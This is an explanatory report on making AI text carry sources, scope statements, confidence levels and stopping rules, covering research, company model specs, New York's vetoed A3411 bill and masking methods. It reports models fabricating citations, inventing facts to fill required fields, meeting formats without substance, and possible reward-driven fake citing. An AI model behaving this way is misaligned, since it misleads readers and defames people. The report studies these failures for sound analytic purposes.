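# Requiring AI text to carry sources, scope, confidence and stopping rules

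## How a language model writes, and where a requirement can act

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their text reads fluently whether or not it is true, and an answer alone doesn't show readers where its claims came from or how far to trust them. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want AI text to meet conditions, called generation-time constraints, while the model is writing it or at the latest before it reaches the reader. The four most relevant here require the model to name its sources, state what its claims cover, state how likely they are to be right, and stop or decline to answer when it lacks grounds for a claim.

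Suppose a tenant in the invented city of Norhaven asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give to end a month-to-month tenancy. The bare answer is one sentence:

> Your landlord must give you 60 days' notice.

With the requirements in force, the tenant might read this instead:

> Your landlord must give you 60 days' notice. Source: Norhaven Housing Code, section 14. Scope: month-to-month tenancies inside the city limits, under the code as it stood on 1 October 2026. Confidence: 90%.

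The scope statement is there because the next city may have a different rule and because councils amend their codes. The confidence figure is useful only if about nine in ten answers with that label turn out right (researchers call this calibration). The fourth requirement leaves no trace in this answer, since it governs when not to give one. In Norhaven it could be a rule that the system must not name a number of days unless it has found the current text of the code. When the search fails, the tenant reads:

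> I could not find Norhaven's current rule on notice, so I can't give you a number of days. The city's housing office can.

Declining in this way is called abstention, and a rule for when a model must stop writing, searching or reasoning is called a termination condition. Sources, scope statements, confidence levels and notices of abstention are all markers, which means information that stays with the text and helps the reader interpret it.

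### One token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so the bare answer above is roughly ten tokens. The model's neural network takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then samples, which means it draws a random number and picks a token according to those probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The network now gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

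A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The network's raw output is a score z for each token, and the program turns scores into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the four words above were the only candidates, raising T from 1 to 2 would cut "all" from 44% to about 35% and lift "that" from 8% to about 15%. The loop runs until the program draws a special token that marks the end of the response or, as *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) notes, until the text reaches a maximum length. Reasoning models also produce tokens that the reader never sees, before the visible answer begins.

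This loop has no lookup step. The model generates "Section 14", "60 days" and "Confidence: 90%" the same way, by sampling tokens that are probable given the tokens before them. It also samples the token that ends the answer. That token becomes likely where answers of that kind usually end, which doesn't reliably indicate whether the model had grounds for what it wrote.

### Where the facts come from

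The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network) each time it predicts the next token badly. The weights come to store facts, which Jurafsky and Martin place mainly in one type of layer, the feedforward layers. But the weights normally don't record which document supplied which fact. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) write in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that models are "often oblivious to the source(s)" of their knowledge, because standard pretraining ignores attribution. A model can therefore state the 60 days correctly and still invent the section number.

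Two studies offer partial exceptions. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 synthetic documents about fictitious people, each containing an identifier, and then used examples to teach it to cite the identifiers. The model could cite, with reasonable accuracy, documents that did not appear in those examples. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real text from Wikipedia, the web and scientific papers, where this simple method did poorly whenever an answer paraphrased its source. They generated extra training text that restated each fact in several ways and tied it to the document's title, which raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points on two small models.

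Another approach searches the model's training text rather than the model itself. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexes all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an openly published model and finds word-for-word matches with an answer in about 4.5 seconds. This works only for someone who has the full training data. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer or as a citation for it. For example, a matching web page that contains the words "60 days' notice" may be about a different city from the one in the answer.

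The usual remedy is retrieval. A search program takes the tenant's question, ranks passages from a collection such as the city's code or the whole web, and gives the model the best few, followed by an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question". The model then predicts tokens as before, but its input now includes the text of section 14. In many newer systems, the model decides when and where to search. Most research on citing uses retrieval. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, counts 126 approaches that use outside documents and 25 that rely on what the model's weights hold.

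Retrieval creates a record that the weights lack, a list of the passages the system fetched. A citation can point to one of these passages, and someone else can open it. But the passages only make certain tokens more probable. Khalifa and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the model relied on the passages, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited even when they had real search results.

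### Formal and substantive compliance

Consider a different answer to the tenant:

> Your landlord must give you 30 days' notice. Source: Norhaven Housing Code, section 41. Scope: month-to-month tenancies inside the city limits, under the code as it stood on 1 October 2026. Confidence: 95%.

A program that looks for a source, a place, a date and a percentage would pass this answer. But Section 41 deals with lighting in stairwells, and the notice period is 60 days. The answer has formal compliance, since every required marker is present and well formed, but it lacks substantive compliance, which requires the markers to be true. A source meets that requirement if it supports the claim, meaning that a fair reading of the source establishes the claim.

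An answer can be correct while its marker is false, or the reverse. For example, "60 days, section 41" gives the correct answer but a false source. If a system declines to answer even though it fetched section 14, its notice of abstention is well-formed but false. Confidence is harder to judge than the other markers. A checker can test a source on a single answer, but needs many answers to test a confidence level, because one in twenty answers given at 95% confidence should be wrong.

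Models that cite from memory often meet a sourcing requirement in form but not in substance. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models for scholarly references and checked 69,557 of the results against three databases. Between 11.4% and 56.8% were fabricated, depending on the model, and Naser describes these references as correctly formatted and nearly impossible to tell from real ones without looking them up. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, since a web search for 75 of the supposed fabrications found 8 real works. Most of the ten models were also small or older, but newer models fabricate references too. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models without web search, the five released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references and got every bibliographic detail right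 in 31.8%. Both studies checked whether the cited work exists, but neither checked whether it supports a claim, so our stairwell citation would have passed.

### Four places to act

The easiest place to put a requirement is in the instructions. Developers place a system prompt, a text the user does not normally see, ahead of every conversation. It can include a line such as "Always cite for any factual claim", which Jurafsky and Martin quote from an early study. Instructions can have a large effect. When Naser put the same topics to the ten models without asking for references, a strict parser found no formal citations in 3,030 responses. But an instruction is only more text for the model to predict from. Gârbacea and Mei (2022), in *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, distinguish a condition, which can be tested on the input, from a constraint, which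 can be tested on the output. A system prompt is part of the input, so whether the model obeyed it has to be tested on the output.

The second place a requirement can act is in training. Training can now take account of conditions on the output, though Gârbacea and Mei wrote in 2022 that it could not. Developers let a model produce whole responses, score them automatically and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Jurafsky and Martin describe one version that rewards formal features such as length, format or the presence of certain keywords, without judging whether the response is correct. A developer who rewarded section numbers in this way would get responses that include them, whether or not the numbers were correct.

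Something similar may already have happened with citations. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families on research mathematics, without internet access. The newer models cited far more, and in every pair the newer model gave more fake references per response. The paper conjectures that developers had trained these models with search tools and rewarded them for grounding claims in what they found, and that the models kept citing when they no longer had the tools. This is an outsider's guess about how the models were trained, but it fits the pattern across three separate developers.

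The third place a requirement can act is the choice of each token. At every step, software around the model can block any token that would break a rule. With the tools in LMQL's *Constraints*, a programmer can limit an answer to a fixed list of options, cap its length or make it stop at a chosen phrase. Of the four places, this is the only one where a rule can make it impossible to write a badly formed marker. It can also constrain content to a small degree. Huang and colleagues allowed their models to cite only titles in the document collection, which rules out invented documents, though a model can still choose the wrong title. In Norhaven, such a rule would block a citation to section 999 but allow one to section 41.

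The last stage is a check on the finished draft by a person, a conventional program or a second model, which can send the draft back, repair it or withhold it. No one can compare the complete claim with the complete source before this stage, so it offers the best chance of catching the stairwell citation. But the checker needs access to the source, which is difficult to get for a tenant's question. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that academic citations can almost always be classed as real or fabricated, because public registries list the works. Legal citations were classed as unverifiable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones.

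Some papers use "generation-time" more narrowly than this report does. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) use the term only for citations that the model writes in the same pass as the answer, and call citations post-hoc if a second pass adds or verifies them on a finished draft. *C²-Cite* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction but uses the term "in-generation", which Schreieder and colleagues apply to systems that decide mid-answer whether to fetch more evidence. Timing affected results in the study by Saxena and colleagues, where human raters judged 78% of answers correct with post-hoc citation and 69% with same-pass citation, although nearly all the methods ran on one small model from 2024. This report counts both same-pass and post-hoc citation as generation-time constraints because both happen before the reader sees anything.

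The term does not cover corrections made after publication. A platform may attach a note to a post, a newspaper may print a correction and a journal may retract a paper, but people have already read the original. The correction has to reach those same readers, and some will already have acted on what they read. For example, a tenant who read "30 days" on Monday may have signed a lease on another flat by Friday.

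## What has been proposed, and the argument for it

The main proposals would require different things. Two groups of academics want AI text held to standards of truth. OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for how their own models should handle uncertainty. New York's legislature passed a bill that required only an on-screen notice.

### Standards for truth

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which it defines as statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard can rise as systems improve. The chatbot's answer of "30 days" to the Norhaven tenant was a negligent falsehood if ordinary systems could have fetched and read section 14. If the council had changed the period that morning, the answer was false but probably not negligent.

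Evans and colleagues distinguish an honest AI, which says only what it believes, from a truthful one, which says only what is true. They prefer truthfulness as the standard, partly because it doesn't require working out what it means for an AI to believe something. An honesty standard can also fail if false statements earn a reward, because training may then produce a system that believes them and so passes every honesty check. Evans and colleagues also don't want to judge statements by the damage they do, since tracing damage is expensive and misses people who never notice that a system deceived them.

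Evans and colleagues give two reasons for holding AI to a stricter standard than people. Penalties for human lying often depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for software. High standards may also be easier to apply to AI, because checkers can monitor its output and automate much of the evaluation. They suggest adjudication bodies to rule on challenged statements and certification bodies to assess whole systems, which either industry or the law could set up. Their standard applies to the claim itself, so a true sentence without a source would meet it. A source would still help the adjudicator, who could look up section 41 and find the passage on stairwell lighting.

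Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry less about obvious fabrications than about small errors stated confidently. They use the term "careless speech" for output that is plausible and helpful but contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. The idea draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. They fear that careless speech will harm science, education and public knowledge over years, even if no single instance does much damage.

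Wachter and colleagues surveyed European Union rules on defamation, privacy, discrimination and public safety, and found that none of them clearly covers subtly wrong AI text. Existing duties to tell the truth mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions. The most promising precedent they found is a German Federal Court of Justice ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They propose a new legal duty for providers of general-purpose models to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their models with "ground truth" (the reference material that counts as correct) and draw on a plural and representative range of sources. The duty would include confidence scoring, to address their complaint that chatbot answers rarely indicate how sure a reader should be.

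### The laboratories' own rules

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which accompanied the first version in 2024, lists "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours. That version also ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Abstaining therefore ranks above giving a wrong answer, even a hedged one.

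On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. None of the five values requires claims to carry sources. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, which is a different approach from a fixed rule about markers.

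The Spec also ranks its rules by how easily someone can override them. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reviews a version in which "Do not lie" was a rule that only an explicit instruction from a user or someone higher up could change, while "Express uncertainty" was a guideline. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that guidelines remain weak defaults in the October version and that context can override them implicitly. A user who asks for short, punchy answers might therefore lose the hedges without asking to.

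As published in January 2026, Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and should not convey more or less confidence than it has, even if that puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. The constitution also holds Claude to professional standards, so when it helps a journalist, it should source and check facts as an exemplary journalist would. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document generally relies on rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue.

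Anthropic's rule on confidence is what Evans and colleagues call an honesty standard, because it compares what Claude says with what Claude believes. Outsiders can't observe beliefs directly, but they can test calibration. Neither company owes them that under these documents, and both can rewrite the rules whenever they like.

### New York's accuracy notice

New York nearly enacted a much smaller requirement. In 2024 Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers. Two of them, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, responded with a bill (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). The version they introduced in January 2025 required a conspicuous warning "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" that outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate" (New York State Senate,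 *Senate Bill S934A*, 2025). The original penalty was $25,000, according to *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

Lawmakers amended the Assembly bill on 19 May and 9 June 2025, according to Open States. The final text, A3411B, is about thirty lines long and no longer contains the words "inappropriate" and "consistently apprise". *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2025) would have required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" on its user interface that its outputs may be inaccurate. The penalty was now at most $1,000 per violation, but each user who didn't get the notice counted as a separate violation, so a company that left it off a service with 100,000 users in the state could have owed up to $100 million. Alston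 & Bird (2026), another law firm, notes that the bill gave private citizens no right to sue and made no distinction between business and consumer systems.

The Assembly voted on 28 January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411*. The Senate followed on 9 March, and Campbell describes the legislature's support as nearly unanimous. The law would have taken effect 90 days after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it.

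The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, sent Hochul a letter on 25 August 2026 asking her to veto the bill. CCIA's *Veto Request on NY A3411* (2026) objects that the bill leaves "conspicuously" and other key terms undefined, that audio-only systems can't display anything, that users learn to ignore constant warnings, and that a compulsory warning may violate the free-speech protection in the First Amendment of the US Constitution. Much of the letter repeats CCIA's *Comments on NY A3411* (2025), sent to an Assembly committee fifteen months earlier, and it still quotes the phrase "consistently apprise", which lawmakers had since removed. Removing that phrase took away most of the basis for the fear that companies would have to insert a spoken warning before every response.

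Other objections applied to the final text too. It still used the word "display", and it did not define what makes a notice "clear and conspicuous". Troutman Pepper Locke points out that New York did define the phrase in an earlier law, which makes sellers disclose when an algorithm has used personal data to set a price. NetChoice, another trade group, complained in its *Letter of Opposition to New York A3411-A* that the definition of AI was broad enough to cover a huge range of products. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor on the bill.

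Hochul vetoed the bill on Friday 20 November 2026. Campbell quotes her as supporting "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but calling this bill "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all", because it covered every generative system regardless of context. She thought that including artistic and expressive content not meant as fact raised constitutional and practical problems. Vanel replied that he had worked with the industry on flexible wording and hoped to reach a compromise with her in 2027.

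The veto was one of 21 in a batch of 61 bills (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). It doesn't look like a general turn against regulating AI. Four days later, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys that run on AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, 2026, *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*). New York had already enacted narrower disclosure laws, including one on algorithmic prices and one on synthetic performers in advertisements.

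### A notice on everything, or a marker on each claim

A3411B would have left every generated sentence unchanged. The same notice would have appeared beside both the correct answer to the Norhaven tenant and the one that cited the stairwell rule. A blanket notice can lower a reader's trust in the whole system, which is useful if that trust was too high, but it doesn't show which answer to doubt.

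Calibrated confidence labels can help a reader find more errors than a blanket notice does. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of its answers right, and a reader has time to check half of them. With only a blanket notice, the reader has to choose at random and will find about half of the errors. Now suppose the chatbot labels half of its answers "98%" and the other half "82%", and both labels are calibrated. The chatbot is no more accurate than before, but 90% of its errors are in the half labeled 82%, so a reader who checks that half will find them.

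The blanket notice has the advantage for a legislature, though, that compliance is easy to check. "May be inaccurate" is true of any system that sometimes errs, so displaying the notice satisfies the law in substance as well as in form, and an inspector need only look at the screen. To check compliance with a law on claim-level markers, someone would have to open section 14 or score thousands of answers.

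Many companies post such notices even where no law requires them. Campbell notes that ChatGPT already shows one on screen, while Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, has a warning in its terms but not where users type their questions. A Georgia case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, suggests one reason a company might want a notice. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT invented a complaint accusing Mark Walters, a radio host with no part in the lawsuit, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that this was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a trial court ruled for the company without a trial.

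The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and that he could not recover damages. Riehl had also seen specific warnings during the conversation that ChatGPT couldn't open the link he supplied and that the lawsuit was newer than its training data. ChatGPT then wrote the summary anyway. A working termination condition would have ended the exchange before ChatGPT produced the accusation that Walters sued over.

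It is unclear whether the notices protected anyone except OpenAI. Riehl already knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he checked. Walters never saw a notice, and one on Riehl's screen would have done little for Walters if Riehl had published the story. The ruling is a weak precedent because it comes from a trial court and rests on several grounds, any of which might have been enough. But a notice costs a company almost nothing, can help it in court and leaves the checking to the user. Wachter and colleagues reproduce one from Microsoft's Bing that told users to "double check the facts before making decisions", while the product description compared Bing to a research assistant. Such a notice gives some protection to users with time and access to the sources, but for everyone else it mainly shifts responsibility from the company to the user.

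Claim-level markers could make a company more accountable for what its AI writes, or give it another way to avoid responsibility. A citation gives the reader something specific to check and commits the company to a statement that can turn out false. But a confidence figure can work as a disclaimer attached to each claim. A cautious company could put "60%" on everything, and only a calibration test would expose the practice.

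### The argument in five premises

Put together from these proposals, the general case for markers runs as follows:

1. Readers treat fluent AI text as authoritative.
2. Correction after release comes late and misses many readers.
3. Models can supply markers that are true.
4. Readers use those markers.
5. The gain exceeds the cost in length, refusals and limits on speech.

If all five hold, AI text should carry markers before it reaches a reader.

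Wachter and colleagues support the claim about fluency with psychology experiments in which people found fast, confident speech more persuasive, and with evidence that the people who rate answers during training find assertive ones more believable. They describe these links as initial and call for more research. The obvious objection is that people learn to allow for this. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024) summarises a 2023 meeting of scholars and digital-rights advocates, where one participant recalled similar panics over Wikipedia and Google that came to nothing. Others replied that people don't always know they are reading a model's text, that models rarely gave sources, and that someone who knows models make mistakes may still not know where they make them. The point about sources is weaker now that many chatbots search the web and link to what they find.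 The third point seems the strongest. It also counts against blanket notices, which only tell readers that models make mistakes, as experienced users already know.

The case against later correction is clearest for published text. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and the company often knows which account received it, so in principle it could send that person a correction. But someone first has to discover the mistake, and in a private conversation there may be nobody but the reader to notice it. Lawsuits are a poor substitute because they need an injured party who finds out about the error, and careless speech as Wachter and colleagues describe it mostly consists of errors too small to sue over. The premise that later correction is inadequate therefore looks sound, though more because errors in private answers go undetected than because corrections travel slowly.

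A more basic objection to the claim that models can supply true markers is that the same process produces both the errors and the markers. Wachter and colleagues write that language models lack "any internal conceptions of expertise or confidence". If they are right, the confidence scores in their proposed duty would just be more plausible text. The reply is that retrieval and checks on the draft can supply or correct markers, so the model need not produce them unaided.

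Even accurate markers don't help if readers ignore them. In its letter, CCIA raises the problem of alert fatigue, citing research on cookie notices and on nurses' responses to medical alarms. Cookie notices resemble the New York proposal because they repeat the same message, and a defender of claim-level markers can answer that theirs vary with the claim. The research on nurses is harder to dismiss, because a medical alarm responds to a particular patient at a particular moment, and nurses still tune alarms out when there are too many.

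The fifth premise depends on whether models can supply true markers and whether readers use them, because markers that are false or ignored have no benefits to outweigh their drawbacks. Both questions are empirical. The later sections on sources, confidence, scope and stopping rules cover the evidence on models, and the section on readers covers the experiments with people.

### What markers would cost

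Added length is the easiest drawback to measure. The tenant's answer grew from 8 words to 33 with a source, a scope statement and a confidence level. The extra words are worth reading in an answer about a lease but would be absurd in a chat about films. Refusals are a bigger drawback, because a system that abstains whenever its search fails will sometimes withhold an answer it would have got right, and the tenant may have no other adviser. An obvious response is to make the requirement stricter as the stakes rise. Most participants in the meeting that Friedl and Nicholas describe leaned that way, preferring attention to specific sectors and risks over a broad duty of truthfulness.

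One participant there doubted that the law needed to do much, because companies already have a commercial interest in accuracy, especially when they sell to businesses. That is plausible when a law firm is buying a research tool, but less plausible for consumer products. If raters and users prefer assertive answers, a company that adds honest hedges may lose users to one that doesn't. Wachter and colleagues consider voluntary technical measures helpful but insufficient.

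Free speech is the most serious obstacle, at least in the United States, because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people or companies speak. CCIA overstated the law when it told Hochul that courts have allowed mandatory warnings only where the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which involved no science, the Supreme Court let a state require purely factual and uncontroversial information in a lawyer's advertising about fees. A federal district court also upheld New York's law on algorithmic prices, but that ruling was on appeal when Troutman Pepper Locke wrote about it in 2026.

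The warning "Outputs may be inaccurate" looks factual and uncontroversial, and OpenAI voluntarily displays much the same sentence. A3411B might therefore have survived a challenge if lawmakers had limited it to systems that people use for information. Claim-level markers would be harder to defend, because requiring a confidence level makes the company express a judgment about each sentence, and requiring a scope statement changes the content of the answer. Evans and colleagues suggest that society may care less about protecting an AI system's right to lie than a person's. But the company that runs the system has its own rights, and so does the user who wants to read the system's output.

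Fiction raises a separate problem. If someone asks for a short story in which a Norhaven landlord throws a family out with three days' notice, the story has no source, and "Confidence: 5%" would be nonsense. A3411B covered text, images, video and audio without exception, and Hochul's objection was strongest on this point. The bill's drafters could have exempted creative work. An exemption is harder to apply to claim-level markers, because a classifier has to decide sentence by sentence what the text asserts as fact. A historical novel contains real dates, and a persuasive essay mixes facts with opinions. The classifier could wrongly add footnotes to a poem or leave a false claim unmarked because it appeared in a story. Applying the requirement only when a user asks a factual question would cover the tenant and leave out most fiction, but it would miss false claims in other kinds of text.

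Someone must still decide what is true. Evans and colleagues warn that any mechanism for judging truth, including the one they propose, will make mistakes, and that political interests could capture it for censorship or propaganda. Even an honest mechanism could entrench current opinions. They suggest targeting only egregious untruths, leaving AI systems free to propose unconventional views, and not tying adjudicators too closely to precedent. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to set the standard. Participants in the 2023 meeting expected that any American rule dictating which standards or sources to use against misinformation would face serious First Amendment challenges. An official arbiter would also conflict with Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should follow the evidence even when government bodies disagree.

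Markers avoid part of this problem, and citations avoid more of it than confidence levels do. To check a citation, someone has to decide whether section 14 supports "60 days", and people who disagree about housing policy can usually agree on that. Nobody has to rule on whether the source is right, unless the law also lists which sources count. Testing whether confidence levels are calibrated requires an answer key, and whoever writes the key decides what is true. That power is harmless when the question is the length of a notice period, but critics of truthfulness standards fear it when the question is a disputed one about vaccines or a war.

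## Ways to enforce a requirement

A developer can ask for a marker in the prompt, train the model to produce it, block any token that would break its format, or check each draft and reject those that fail. Prompting and training guarantee nothing. Blocking guarantees the marker's format, and checking guarantees whatever the checker can reliably test.

### Asking in the prompt

A developer can write the requirement into the system prompt, for example "End every factual claim with a source, a scope statement and a confidence level." This adds a few dozen tokens to each conversation, takes effect immediately and doesn't require access to the model's weights. But it only makes compliant text more likely and doesn't guarantee it.

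Compliance also falls as instructions pile up. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with 1 to 12 simultaneous constraints. These came from 36 types, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding the letter "e", and programs carried out 369,753 checks. The average share of constraints that responses met followed the formula

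72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

where k is the number of constraints in the task. At eight constraints, responses met any given one about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Failures were nearly independent of one another, so the chances roughly multiply. (If every response had the same 41% chance on every constraint, all eight would hold less than 0.1% of the time. The real figure is presumably higher because it pools strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones.) GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, fell below a 50% chance of meeting every constraint at seven constraints. Twelve of the models did so at three or fewer.

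These numbers probably overstate the problem for markers, because many of the constraints are puzzles that involve counting words or tracking letters. Adding a source line is more like including a required word, which models did 98% of the time when it was the only constraint and 80% of the time across all the tests. Some models also hit their output limits. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Still, the tenant's answer needs three markers and a stopping rule, and a real system prompt adds instructions about tone, length and safety.

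Vasileva's programs tested only the form of a response, and the models often supplied the form without the content. One constraint required blocks of code, and the blocks were empty in 82% of the responses that passed.

### Training for compliance

Repeatedly scoring a model's responses and adjusting its weights makes it comply more often without a reminder. This method requires most of its resources up front, for computing and for building the scoring program, and only someone with access to the weights can use it.

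Such training can make violations rare but not impossible. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) gives the example of a model that must never write the word "bad". Even if a developer fine-tunes the model on texts without that word, "bad" keeps some chance of being selected at every step, because the formula that turns the network's scores into probabilities uses exponentials, which are always greater than zero. Rare violations are acceptable for many purposes. Few people would object to a model that omitted its source line once in a million answers, but a developer would need millions of tests to show that the rate was that low.

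Kim and colleagues also prove a more general limit. Their ideal is a model that always meets the constraint and otherwise behaves as before, so that the acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities. Let a(y) be the probability that the original model writes text y, and let b(y) be 1 if y meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal distribution is then

g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z

where Z is the total probability that the original model gave to acceptable texts. The theorem is that for some models and constraints, no model that writes token by token in a reasonable time can match g exactly.

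The proof uses a model that writes out a hard puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. A token-by-token model that matched g could never write out an unsolvable puzzle. Its probabilities would provide a fast test of whether a puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists believe that no such test exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP). The theorem rules out a training method that works for every constraint, but some constraints may still be easy, and a rule such as "cite a section that exists" is far simpler than the puzzle.

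### Blocking tokens with a mask

A mask restricts which tokens a model can pick as it generates text. The developer specifies a format, often as a schema, which is a list of named fields and what each may contain. Before each token is picked, software finds the tokens that would fit the format, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. With LMQL, a programmer can write the rules in terms of ordinary text, and the software translates them into masks. If no mask can satisfy a rule, generation fails early, which saves the computation needed to finish an invalid answer.

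Masking can guarantee the form of a model's output. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, a model using the feature of that name will not omit a required field or fill one with a value outside the permitted list. An earlier "JSON mode" helped models write valid JSON (a common format for labelled data) but could not ensure that the JSON followed a particular schema, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). The new feature combined masking with extra training. In OpenAI's own test, the new model followed complex schemas 100% of the time, while an older model did so less than 40% of the time. The mask has to run where the model runs, so outsiders can use it with a commercial model only if the company offers it. Masking also takes some computing at every token.

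But rescaling can change an answer's content. Suppose the search for Norhaven's notice rule has failed and the model has reached the source field. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to "no source found", 0.2 to source A and 0.1 to source B. If the format forbids an empty source field, the mask removes the 0.7 and the software divides the other two numbers by 0.3, which raises source A to 0.67 and source B to 0.33. The system would have reported "no source found" 70% of the time, but with the mask it always cites a source, in an answer that has the correct form.

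Real models behave similarly. Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, showed 13 models a social-media post with thousands of likes and replies but withheld the text of the replies, then asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it could answer in prose, and in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a form with a required field for sentiment. When every field also accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, it never invented one. These trials used no mask, so the request for a completed form was enough to produce the invented reactions. Usman also told six of the models not to guess, but for four of them the instruction had no effect once the form had required fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to fill in the form and explained why in prose. That reply is honest, but it breaks any software that expects a form, and a mask would have blocked it.

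Permitting an empty answer did not stop the smaller models from inventing reactions. All nine open-weight models in the study (models whose weights anyone can download) still did so in 60–100% of trials. Usman then applied a real mask to five of them, again permitting "insufficient evidence", and all five invented a reaction every time.

The wording of the permitted answer may matter too. Suppose the model's 0.7 consists of 0.68 for "I could not find a source" and 0.02 for "NONE", and the format accepts only "NONE". After rescaling, the admission has a 6% chance. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested small models that had to pick one of ten software tools or answer "None". A mask that allowed only the ten names and "None" improved the choice of tool when one was suitable, but when none was, it cut correct "None" answers by up to 29.5 percentage points compared with free writing. Part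 of the loss came from limiting the answer to one line, which by itself lowered the score by 20 points in one test. The harm to individual answers grew steeply once the tokens blocked by the mask held more than about half of the model's probability.

A rule that demands at least three sources could cause similar trouble. *Padding to k* (2026) found that a minimum count in a schema makes open-weight models pad their lists. It tested lists of extracted items, but a list of sources works the same way. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI structured outputs* that every field had to be required when OpenAI launched the feature, so a developer who wanted to allow an answer such as "unknown" had to include it among the permitted values. Anyone who masks a source field should also include such a value, then test whether the model ever uses it.

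### Do strict formats make models reason worse?

Strict formats may also lower accuracy on questions the model could otherwise answer. The dispute over this began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models of the time. Accuracy on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter. On school arithmetic, LLaMA 3 8B scored 75% in plain text and 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema, although Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 89% either way. On classification tasks, strict formats often did as well or better, perhaps because they ruled out invalid answers. Some of the loss occurred because GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode, on one word-puzzle task, always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer.

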